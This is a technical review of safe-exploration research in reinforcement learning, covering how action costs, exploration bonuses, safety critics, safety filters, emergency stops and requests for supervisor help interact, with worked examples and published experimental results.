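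It is also not always optimal to become cautious when resources are low. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analysed agents that must stop when their budget reaches zero. In their example, an AI assistant chooses between a moderate and a very detailed answer, and its budget is the user's patience. The moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. The detailed answer gains 10 points with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

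When the assistant has many points left, the moderate answer is better. But suppose it has only 10 points left and one answer to give. It can't lose more than those 10 points, so the moderate answer now averages 8 and the detailed answer 9. The detailed answer therefore looks better, even though the user still bears the full loss of 100.

When many steps remain, the need to survive pushes the agent towards safe actions. Near the end of its task, however, a safety-critical system could take a serious risk because its own losses are limited. A coefficient that only reduces exploration doesn't remove this incentive, because it comes from the task reward.

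### Newer work on limited budgets

Since Wang and colleagues published RAEB at AAAI in 2023, nobody appears to have independently repeated its experiments or reported a better method on the same nine tasks. Later work has used similar ideas for other kinds of budget.

The closest match is in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026). Its algorithm has a limited budget for evaluating options, and sets the weight on exploration to

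$$\beta_t = \beta_{\text{start}}\Big(\frac{B_{\text{remaining}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\Big)^{\gamma} + \beta_{\min}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is equivalent to RAEB's formula, and RAEB's settings for goods correspond to $\beta_{\text{start}} = 0.2$ and $\beta_{\min} = 0.05$. But the falling weight has a different purpose here, which is to move the advertising algorithm from trying new options to checking the best one. In RAEB, the agent can predict the fall and has an incentive to avoid it by saving the resource. The advertising algorithm protects its budget more directly, by reserving enough for a fixed number of final evaluations.

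*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) also reduces exploration as a budget runs down. Here the budget limits how many rewards the learner can ask to have labelled. The reduction can be steady or come mostly at the start or end.

The best measurements of such a schedule's effect come from language models. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, with limits on searches and output length. It keeps several lines of enquiry open, gives each a value $V$, and picks one to continue with probability proportional to $V^{1/r}$, where $r$ is the share of the budget left. If two lines have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the system picks the better one 67% of the time with a full budget, 80% with half the budget left, and 99.9% with a tenth left.

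With a limit of ten searches, the system without the budget rule gave exactly the right answer 30.9% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions. Adding the rule raised this to 38.8%. With five searches, the full system scored 33.8%, slightly above the 33.4% scored by a simpler method that used 20 searches and took a majority vote over several independent attempts. These gains come from rationing searches while answering a question, without training the model, so the results don't show whether such a rule would help an agent during training.

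*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions by searching. During training, the agent gets a running count of its remaining budget and prompts that guide its reasoning. The researchers gradually remove both. Afterwards, the agent needs only the total budget and decides how to use it.

Recent work on physical robots has found ways to save energy without a novelty bonus. In *EAAE* (2026), a battery-powered drone maps an unknown space, predicting how much energy each possible flight path would use before choosing where to go next. In simulation, this used less energy than methods that chose the nearest or most informative target, with similar exploration times and map quality. This method requires a good model of the drone's power use, which Wang and colleagues' agents didn't have.

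*Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow* (2026) also studies gliders, which here must gain energy from differences in wind speed. It trains them with SAC and handles exploration mainly through the training conditions. The glider starts each episode with enough speed to fly, on a nearly level path and heading roughly across the wind. The tasks also follow a curriculum, a planned sequence that makes learning more stable.

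A similar approach might work for the delivery tasks. The Surprise agent did better when it had more goods, so a designer could start training in a simulator with a large supply and reduce it as the agent improves. Wang and colleagues compared different fixed supplies but didn't try reducing the supply during training, so it isn't known whether RAEB would still outperform an agent trained this way.

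## Combining an action cost with an exploration bonus

RAEB protects a scarce resource by shrinking the exploration bonus as the supply falls. Where nothing runs out but each intervention still has a price, a designer can leave the bonus alone and subtract the price separately:

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c(a) + \beta\, b(s,a)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for an intervention and 0 for the null action, $\lambda$ is the cost of an intervention, $b$ measures novelty and $\beta$ sets its weight. The agent incurs the cost immediately each time it intervenes. It can't weigh the benefit of intervening until it has experienced that benefit, and until then the bonus is its only reason to intervene.

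### How many tries a bonus buys

Suppose the novelty of an action is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th try, $\beta$ is 1 and the price is 0.5. A short-sighted agent, which compares only the immediate bonus with the price, breaks even on the fourth try. The fifth would earn a bonus of 0.45, so it stops after four. In general, it keeps trying as long as

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}} \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \le \Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big)^2$$

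Halving the price therefore quadruples the number of tries. If each try finds a reward with probability 0.1, four tries miss it $0.9^4$ of the time, or 66%. Rarer rewards need a much lower price:

| Price | Tries | Chance of missing a 1-in-10 reward | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 19% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 100 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 400 | under 0.01% | 2% |

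The size of the reward makes no difference to these figures. If the 1-in-10 reward were worth 100 points, each try would be worth 10 points on average, twenty times the action cost of 0.5. But this can't affect the agent's choices until it has received the reward at least once. Looking further ahead doesn't help much either, because the bonus shrinks with each try, unless the action leads to unfamiliar states with bonuses of their own.

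The benefit of a warning is harder to discover than a reward, because it consists of collisions that don't happen. In the lorry's closing gap, a collision follows 10% of silences and 2% of warnings. After four warnings and four silences, there is a 61% chance that no collision has occurred. The agent then has no evidence that warning is better. With sixteen of each, the chance is still 13%.

The effect of the bonus also depends on what it counts. If it counts all warnings together and 5% of steps are dangerous, all four tries fall on harmless steps 81% of the time. A bonus that counts each kind of state separately provides four tries for the dangerous steps.

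### Settling on doing nothing

The usual demonstration is Continuous Mountain Car, the simulated task that Wang and colleagues adapted for deliveries. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for the energy it uses. As *Optimal Initialization of Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out, small adjustments to the controller always look better if they reduce acceleration, but a car that doesn't accelerate never reaches the top.

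*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured how often this trap catches a standard learner, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns real-valued actions and explores by adding random noise. The action cost was $0.1a^2$ points per step for an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1. With noise added to the actions, the car reached the top within 50,000 steps in only 22% of 1,000 trials. Adding the noise to the neural network's parameters instead raised this to 42%. The paper also tested a goal exploration process, which ignores the task reward and picks random targets, such as a position to reach. It reached the top after about 3,800 steps on average, often while its policies were still essentially random.

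So the task is easy for a program that ignores the reward. Colas and colleagues conclude that the energy cost misleads DDPG until it finds the top. This is plausible, but they didn't run DDPG without the energy cost, so some of the gap may come from how the two methods explore. An agent can also stop reaching the goal for other reasons. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) tested a planning agent on a version of the same car. Without its exploration terms, the agent reached the goal in the first episode in five of ten runs, while its model was still random, but it never reached the goal after the second episode. According to the paper, the agent stops exploring once its model is accurate.

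Discounting strengthens the incentive to stay still. DDPG used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward of 100 that arrives after $T$ steps has a discounted value of $100 \times 0.99^T$ at the start, while full acceleration until then has a discounted cost of $10\,(1-0.99^T)$. The reward exceeds the cost only if the climb takes fewer than about 240 steps. A slower climb at full power therefore has a lower return than staying still.

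Penalties for failure can have the same effect. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a deep Q-learning agent to cross an island, where stepping into water brought a penalty and ended the episode. After some early accidents, the agent moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and didn't consistently reach the goal. It had learned low values for every square, including the safe ones. When the researchers included the distance to the nearest water in the agent's state, it learned which squares were risky and explored the rest. The penalty for stepping into water is a safety cost that depends on the agent's location, whereas an alert has the same action cost in every state. But a warning system may need similar help, such as an input that measures danger, to learn when an alert is worthwhile.

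A penalty can increase exploration. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a penalty on actions that the environment didn't allow cut repeated violations from about 10 to 5 per episode. The language-model agents then explored more widely and succeeded more often. The penalty applied only to actions that could not work, so it left more steps for actions that might. A fixed penalty on every alert can't do this, because it discourages useful and useless alerts equally.

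### Paying for surprising interventions

The bonus can also be too strong. A driver's reaction to a warning is hard to predict, while a quiet stretch of road is not, so a bonus for surprise may keep rewarding the system for warning. Suppose the $n$th warning earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ plus a constant 0.3 for the unpredictable part of the reaction. With an action cost of 0.25, the system never stops warning. A cost of 0.5 stops it after 25 warnings, but also limits an equally unfamiliar action with predictable effects to four tries.

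*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) added a distracting action to a mountain car task, which froze the car and returned random observations. The researchers measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each method visited over five runs. A bonus based on learning progress, which rewards the agent when its predictions improve rather than when they are wrong, had the smallest drop in coverage, 12.4%. The researchers had removed the task's energy cost, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cost on the useless action would have protected the other methods.

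### When the bonus fades first

Designers usually want an exploration bonus to disappear eventually. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends that it fade to zero once the agent has learned how its environment works. An action cost normally stays because it is part of the designer's objective.

If the exploration bonus fades on a fixed schedule, it can become too small to offset the action cost in states the agent discovers late, and rare dangerous states are the most likely to be discovered late. Suppose $\beta$ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over training and the action cost is 0.25. At the start, the bonus justifies trying an action 16 times in an unfamiliar state. Halfway through training, it justifies only four tries in a newly discovered state, and three-quarters of the way through, only one. After that, the bonus is too small to offset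 the action cost of even the first try.

The nearest evidence comes from video games without action costs. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that a fading bonus generally did better than a constant one on 61 Atari games, but the best schedule varied. In *Carnival*, one method set the bonus's weight automatically. It raised the weight near the end of training, when a steady fade would have lowered it, and its score jumped.

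### A multiplier that reacts to exploration

When the action cost is a Lagrange multiplier, exploration can increase it. In the 100-step example, the limit is an average of 10 alerts per episode, the correct multiplier is 2, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.03. An agent that explores by alerting at random half the time issues 50 alerts per episode, so the multiplier rises by 1.2 each episode. After nine episodes it is 10.8, more than the 10 points that an alert saves at a dangerous step.

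Even if exploration then stops and the agent has learned the value of every alert, it issues no alerts for three episodes. For the next 53, it alerts only at the dangerous steps, while the action cost gradually falls to 2. Nine episodes of exploration therefore lead to 56 episodes with too few alerts. An agent that had underestimated the benefit of alerting would go longer without alerting and would collect no evidence to correct the mistake.

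A designer can avoid this by updating the action cost only from episodes without exploration. That makes sense in a simulator, where nobody hears the exploratory alerts, but on the road those alerts disturb drivers and should be included in the update.

This argument is based on arithmetic, and the closest experiment suggests a different cause. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that used a Lagrange multiplier, got stuck and never reached their goal. They attribute the failure to overestimating the cost of the safe route, not to a rise in the multiplier.

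### Introducing the cost later

The simplest remedy is to set the action cost to zero until the agent has learned the task. The agent can then try actions any number of times without penalty, and by the time the cost is introduced, it knows what they achieve.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested this on simulated robots. Their reward combines a task term with a behaviour term that penalises things like effort and jerky movement:

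$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Training starts with $w = 0$. Once the task reward stops improving, $w$ rises gradually to its target. The program stores the two rewards separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience whenever $w$ changes.

On four tasks with a robot arm and a target weight of 0.25, the average success rate rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot, the average success rate over three target weights rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. The exact schedule mattered little. Adding the penalty all at once worked nearly as well as phasing it in over 200,000 steps. Switching after 250,000 steps was too early to get the full benefit, but it still beat imposing the full penalty from the start.

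At a weight of 0.75, where the behaviour term counts three times as much as the task, the robot arm's success rate was near zero with or without the schedule, probably because doing little scored higher under the final reward than attempting the task. A schedule can help an agent find a good policy, but it doesn't change which policy scores highest under the final reward.

The evidence is mixed. *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a lorry-driving agent in stages, adding the energy cost after the agent had learned to drive safely and reduce the driver's time. Freitag and colleagues cite this work as finding that such staging was largely ineffective. Their own method helped most where penalties hindered exploration, and a lorry already moving along a road may have less to discover than a robot arm learning to use a tool.

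A penalty can grow with the agent's knowledge instead of following a schedule. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) penalize emergency stops less while the agent is uncertain whether they are necessary.

### Separate estimates and separate explorers

An agent that learns only the combined reward can't tell whether an action has a low value because it is expensive or because it is useless. Keeping three estimates makes the difference visible:

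$$Q^{\text{total}} = Q^{\text{task}} - \lambda\, Q^{\text{cost}} + \beta\, Q^{\text{bonus}}$$

For a fixed policy and a single discount factor, this equals the value of the combined reward exactly. The designer can then change $\lambda$ or $\beta$ without discarding what the agent has learned, although the change also alters the best policy, so the estimates need updating. If the agent has never found the benefit, $Q^{\text{task}}$ will be as wrong with separate estimates as without them.

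A stronger version uses one policy to gather experience and another to act afterward. Colas and colleagues ran a goal exploration process first, then gave DDPG the experience it recorded. On a simulated running robot whose reward also included an energy cost, DDPG's average final score rose from 4,961 to 5,740. On the mountain car, DDPG improved only slightly and did worse than the exploration process alone, since it still had to learn from the rewards that process had found.

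McCarthy and colleagues developed ORAC, a more cautious exploration method. It uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, so unfamiliar actions appear to have high reward and low cost. It also gives cost less weight where the predicted total cost is below the limit.

They tested it in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short one usually cost 2 but occasionally 20, when a guard was present. The long one always cost 4. The limit was 5, applied to the average of the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long route was acceptable. The comparison method had the same limit but no separate explorer:

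| Chance of a guard | Runs that found the long route, standard method | Runs that found the long route, ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

Each figure comes from ten runs. The results depended on a small reward that McCarthy and colleagues placed in a corner of the maze to draw the agents towards the long route. The gains were modest on standard robot navigation tasks. ORAC is also designed to make only the final policy safe, so its exploration policy may exceed the limit during training.

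In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to control that cost as well. Their method, COX-Q, starts from the action the main policy would take and shifts it. If the predicted cost is below the limit, only reward determines the direction of the shift. Otherwise, COX-Q chooses a direction that it doesn't expect to reduce reward or increase cost. It then limits the size of the shift. For example, if the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and a full shift would add 4, COX-Q makes half the shift.

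Li and colleagues report that their agents learned efficiently and kept costs under control while training in simulated walking, navigation and driving. They acknowledge that controlling costs depends on accurate cost estimates, which the agent doesn't have early on.

### Over-cautious safety critics

COX-Q and ORAC both rely on a safety critic, a network that predicts future cost. If its predictions are too low, the agent takes risks it shouldn't. To avoid this, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trained its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) added an "intrinsic cost" near unsafe states stored in the agent's memory. This cost works like a reversed exploration bonus, keeping the agent away from certain states.

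Overestimating has its own drawback. If the critic predicts high costs everywhere, the agent can't tell which way safety lies. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, address this with a critic that adds caution mainly where its predictions are uncertain and the expected cost is above average. They compared it with a standard critic, a conservative one, and DDPG without a critic. These are the average rewards and costs per episode on three tasks:

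| Critic | CarButton1 reward | CarButton1 cost | CarButton2 reward | CarButton2 cost | FetchReach reward | FetchReach cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 | −4.36 | 8.19 |
| Standard | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 | 1.98 | 3.18 |
| Conservative | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 | −1.53 | 3.91 |
| Uncertainty-aware | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 | 3.92 | 3.20 |

In the first two tasks, a simulated car presses buttons among hazards, and in the third, a robot arm reaches for a target. The new critic earned the highest reward in all three but did not always have the lowest cost. The paper's main safety figure, a reduction of about 40% in violations, matches the comparison with plain DDPG on CarButton1. The conservative critic reduced costs slightly more than the new critic on that task.

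The better evidence for the method is a test of the critic's predictions in another car task. The agent learns from how predicted cost changes between actions. Bethell and colleagues measured the error in those changes at 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the standard critic and 0.10 for their own.

These are all safety costs. Overestimating danger tends to make a robot hold back, but a warning system will warn too often if it overestimates the risk of a collision. It would go silent only if the critic overestimated the cost of the warnings themselves.

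### Putting a limit on the bonus

Chen and colleagues turn the relation between task and bonus into a constraint. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), maximises task reward plus bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without a bonus. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so EIPO trains two policies together. The first learns from

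$$(1+\alpha)\, r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{bonus}}$$

and the second from the task reward alone. If the first falls behind the second on the task, $\alpha$ rises and the bonus matters less. If the first is ahead, $\alpha$ falls and exploration gets more weight.

On the 61 Atari games, an ordinary bonus beat plain PPO with a probability of 0.49, so it was about as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO beat plain PPO with a probability of 0.65 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67) and beat the fading bonus with a probability of 0.59. On games where exploration is hard, EIPO did about as well as the ordinary bonus. EIPO's gains were less consistent with a different kind of bonus.

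Adding an action cost to EIPO could backfire. Suppose the task reward includes the cost, and the agent hasn't yet found the benefit of acting. The policy trained only on the task reward learns to do nothing and scores zero. The policy that also receives the exploration bonus tries acting four times, loses 0.5 points each time, and scores −2, so it appears to be failing at the task and $\alpha$ rises. When $\alpha$ reaches 1, the penalty for each try has effectively doubled, and the agent tries once instead of four times, so the constraint would enforce inaction. Leaving the cost out of the comparison until the agent has learned the task would avoid this, but Chen and colleagues didn't test action costs.

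A simpler limit fails in the same way. *CDE* (2025), a method for training language models, caps the curiosity bonus at a fraction of the size of the task reward. If that reward is −0.5 for a fruitless action and the fraction is one half, the bonus is at most 0.25, so the agent loses at least 0.25 even on its first try. The cap suits tasks where the reward measures success, but not tasks where the agent at first receives only the action cost.

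### Potential-based shaping

Another approach gives the agent early hints that cancel out by the end of the episode. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is higher for more promising states, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

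If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the discounted shaping terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. This guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state and the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the task. An ordinary novelty bonus doesn't qualify, because no later term cancels the reward the agent gets for reaching a new state.

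For the mountain car, the potential could be one point per metre of height. Without discounting, a one-metre climb with an energy penalty of 0.5 points earns a net 0.5 points immediately. Rolling back down loses the point gained from the climb, so the car can't gain reward overall by rocking back and forth.

Hints may not be enough in practice. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) used the mountain car to test a variant in which the potential also depends on the action. The energy cost was $a^2$ per step, ten times the cost in *GEP-PG*, so 100 steps at full power would cancel the whole reward for reaching the top. The agent learned to reach the goal in only 40% of trials.

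Shaping also leaves the action cost unchanged, so if the cost is high enough that doing nothing is best, doing nothing is still best with shaping. And the designer has to know roughly which states are promising, which is part of what exploration is supposed to find out.

### Exploring in a simulator

None of these experiments tested an alerting system. A sensible precaution for alerts is to explore only in a simulator, where the action cost can start at zero because no driver hears the warnings. Rerunning each encounter without the warning also measures the warning's benefit directly, which makes some of the exploration bonus unnecessary.

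The simulated driver is the weak point, because its responses to warnings are only as realistic as the designer's model. Li and colleagues say that some agents, such as those that drive in mixed traffic or give healthcare advice, must learn in the real world because simulations have limited realism and the agents need to interact with people.

Real-world training calls for a stricter standard. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires safety in every training episode but accepts poor performance during learning. An action cost on warnings works against that standard because it discourages the system from trying a warning and encourages it to try staying silent, even when a gap is closing. A system that keeps learning on the road therefore needs a rule against staying silent in known danger, whatever its action cost and exploration bonus.

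## Costs on emergency stops, filter corrections and requests for help

Some actions are themselves safety measures. A self-driving lorry might make an emergency stop, let a safety filter correct its steering, or ask a remote supervisor what to do. Stops block traffic and questions take up the supervisor's time, so a designer may want fewer of them. But an agent penalised for each one may learn to avoid them even when they are needed.

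The danger of penalizing a safety measure depends largely on what triggers the measure. A penalty can suppress the measure if the agent decides when to use it, but if a fixed rule triggers it, the penalty can only change how often the agent gets into situations where the rule applies.

### Emergency stops

Suppose the agent controlling the lorry chooses when to stop, and the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 30 for a stop. An optimal agent then stops only if stopping lowers the probability of a collision by more than 30 percentage points. In MASE, the algorithm in which Wachi and colleagues penalise emergency stops, the agent does not make that decision.

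In MASE, every action has a safety cost $g(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, which must stay at or below a threshold $b$ at every step, even during training. The agent doesn't know these costs in advance. It has an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ and a margin of error $\Gamma(s,a)$, and the true cost lies within that margin with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent may choose any action that is safe even in the worst case:

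$$\mu(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a) \le b$$

If no action in the next state $s'$ passes this test, the algorithm makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the system to a safe starting state. It then replaces the reward for the action that led there with a penalty:

$$\hat r = -\frac{c}{\min_{a}\Gamma(s',a)}$$

The emergency stop happens regardless of the size of the penalty, so the agent can avoid the penalty only by staying out of states where it has no certified action.

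The penalty depends on uncertainty because early stops may be unnecessary. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent estimates the cost of every action at 0.3, with a margin of 0.4. The worst case is 0.7, so the algorithm stops and applies a penalty of $2.5c$, although the actions are probably safe. If the margin shrinks to 0.05, the worst case is 0.35 and no stop is needed. If the estimate is instead 0.6 with a margin of 0.05, the stop is justified and the penalty is $20c$. MASE also revises the penalties in its stored experience as its estimates improve, so that needless early stops don't continue to affect the policy.

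Wachi and colleagues proved that MASE respects the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the margins are valid. They also proved that the penalty eventually leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy always stays at least $\zeta$ below the threshold, every margin has shrunk to $\zeta/2$ or less, and $c$ is large enough. With $\zeta = 0.1$ and 100 undiscounted steps worth up to 1 point each, $c$ must exceed 5. Every stop then loses more than 100 points, the most an episode can earn, so no plan that relies on being stopped is worthwhile.

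Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot could take at most 20 unsafe steps per episode. MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training. Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, exceeded it in some episodes, and three other methods exceeded it repeatedly. MASE also learned better policies than Sauté RL from less experience, but its final policy earned less reward than those of the other methods. They suggest that overcautious stops kept the agent from exploring.

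The perfect safety record is less impressive than it looks, because a simple rule that ended each episode after 20 unsafe steps would also have kept to the limit. In these tasks, the threshold at each step is the unused part of the allowance of 20. One step can use at most 1 unit, so without discounting, every action passes the test until less than 1 unit remains. The standard forms of the other methods have no emergency stop.

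MASE also assumes that stopping is safe and always possible. That is reasonable for a robot on a laboratory floor, but a lorry that stops on a motorway may cause a collision, and a drone can't safely stop its motors in mid-air.

### Penalising a safety filter's corrections

A safety filter can be less disruptive than a stop, because it replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one and lets the system continue. If the lorry's agent proposes to turn the wheels by 5 degrees and the filter allows at most 2, the filter turns them by 2 degrees. The designer can then penalise the agent in several ways.

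A penalty for violating a constraint applies only if the lorry leaves its safe region, which a working filter prevents. A fixed penalty applies whenever the filter steps in, so proposals of 2.1 and 5 degrees receive the same penalty. If the filter reduces both to 2 degrees, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction is 0.01 units for the first and 9 units for the second, so the agent can learn which proposal was closer to being safe.

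A correction penalty has an advantage over a penalty on alerts, because the agent can avoid it without getting worse at its task. If the filter would reduce a 5-degree action to 2 degrees, an agent that proposes 2 gets the same result without the penalty. In principle, the best policy never needs correcting, whatever the penalty's weight. But an agent that explores by adding noise to its actions will trigger corrections near the limit, so a heavy penalty can push it to stay farther from the limit than necessary.

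Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained agents to fly a small drone in a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would have been unsafe. One group trained without a filter and lost a fixed amount for each violation. The other trained with a filter, lost points in proportion to the squared correction, and began each episode in a state that the filter could certify as safe. The highest possible return was 250:

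| Training method | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| No filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
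| Filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The filter nearly eliminated unsafe steps in training. Training with it also needed much less experience, although each step took about five times as long to compute. The filter had little effect on the final return. On a real drone, with a maximum return of 375, the best agent trained with a filter scored 316.1 and the better of the two trained without one scored 311.7, a small difference given standard deviations of around 14.

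The fourth column shows why a policy trained this way still needs its filter. With a low penalty weight, the return fell from over 210 to 31 or less without the filter. The filter had corrected these agents' mistakes during training, so they had never experienced the consequences. With weights of 10 and 100, the return hardly changed, but the agents still violated constraints without the filter, so a good return is not evidence that a filter has become unnecessary.

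Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that penalising the squared correction worked best in their experiments, but they give no figures for a fixed penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than both fixed penalties and no penalty.

Markgraf and colleagues explain why some penalty may be needed. If the filter changes proposals of 3, 5 and 8 degrees to 2 degrees, all three earn the same reward, which they call action aliasing. The critic, a network that predicts the value of each proposal, then learns that all three are equally good. The agent improves by following the slope of these predictions, but here they are flat, so they can't guide it back towards 2 degrees. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the slope.

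They tested several weights on four simulated tasks. With an algorithm called TD3, these were the average returns, followed by the average number of corrections per episode in brackets:

| Task | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −29.3 (0) | −23.3 (0) | −45.5 (0) |
| Balancing a quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −49.8 (170) | −43.8 (64) | −43.3 (66) | −42.8 (46) |
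| Navigating past obstacles | −34.2 (84) | −34.2 (86) | −32.7 (80) | −39.1 (94) | −48.1 (97) |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −20.0 (0) | −23.1 (0) | −20.9 (0) |

The quadrotor did best with the highest penalty weight, the navigation task with a weight of 0.5, and the other two tasks with no penalty. Results varied a lot between runs, so the small differences mean little, but no single weight suited every task. Balancing is the easiest task to combine with a penalty, because the upright position is both safe and the goal. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, so the best route runs along the edge of the safe region.

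In that task, a high weight even increased the number of corrections. The agent could have avoided every correction by proposing the filter's action itself, so the increase was a failure of training and not a sensible trade-off. Results from the energy task support this reading. With TD3, avoiding corrections came with a lower return, but with another algorithm, A2C, a weight of 2 cut corrections from 17.5 to 2.2 per episode without reducing the return.

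Markgraf and colleagues also built the filter into the policy, so that the agent could calculate how the filter would change each proposed action. Aliasing did more harm in this design. They then added either a separate critic to predict future penalties or a direct penalty on the size of each correction. With either addition, the design usually matched or beat the simpler one, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

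### Asking a supervisor

With a request for help, the agent usually has to decide for itself that it needs a safety measure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analysed an agent that faces $T$ situations in a row. In each one it can act alone or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. An action's payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the amount by which the mentor would have done better:

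$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{agent's action})$$

The agent never sees the payoffs and can learn only by asking for help. Asking carries no penalty in this model, but the share of steps on which the agent asks must fall towards zero as $T$ grows. Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent applies advice from situation $x'$ in situation $x$, the payoff falls by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

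They first show that this isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose there are a million steps, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, and the right action in one kind says nothing about the right action in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 kinds, and is wrong about 450,000 times. With $L = 1$, each wrong action in their construction adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

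The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random times and whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Learning from the answers limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one.

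If $n$ numbers describe each situation, regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds after a million steps are:

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The guarantee is therefore of little use in complex situations until the agent has had an enormous amount of experience. It also compares the agent with the mentor, so its value depends on how good the mentor is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Markov decision processes in which some mistakes are permanent. Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps.

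Penalizing the agent for asking questions would undermine this guarantee. If it skipped questions in unfamiliar situations to avoid the penalty, the part of the proof that limits the harm from a single mistake would no longer apply.

### Language-model agents that pay for each call

Researchers have trained language-model agents with a cost on outside help, such as searching the web, running code or asking the user a question. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of long tasks for AI assistants. A language model judged that the agent could have dropped or merged 68% of its tool calls.

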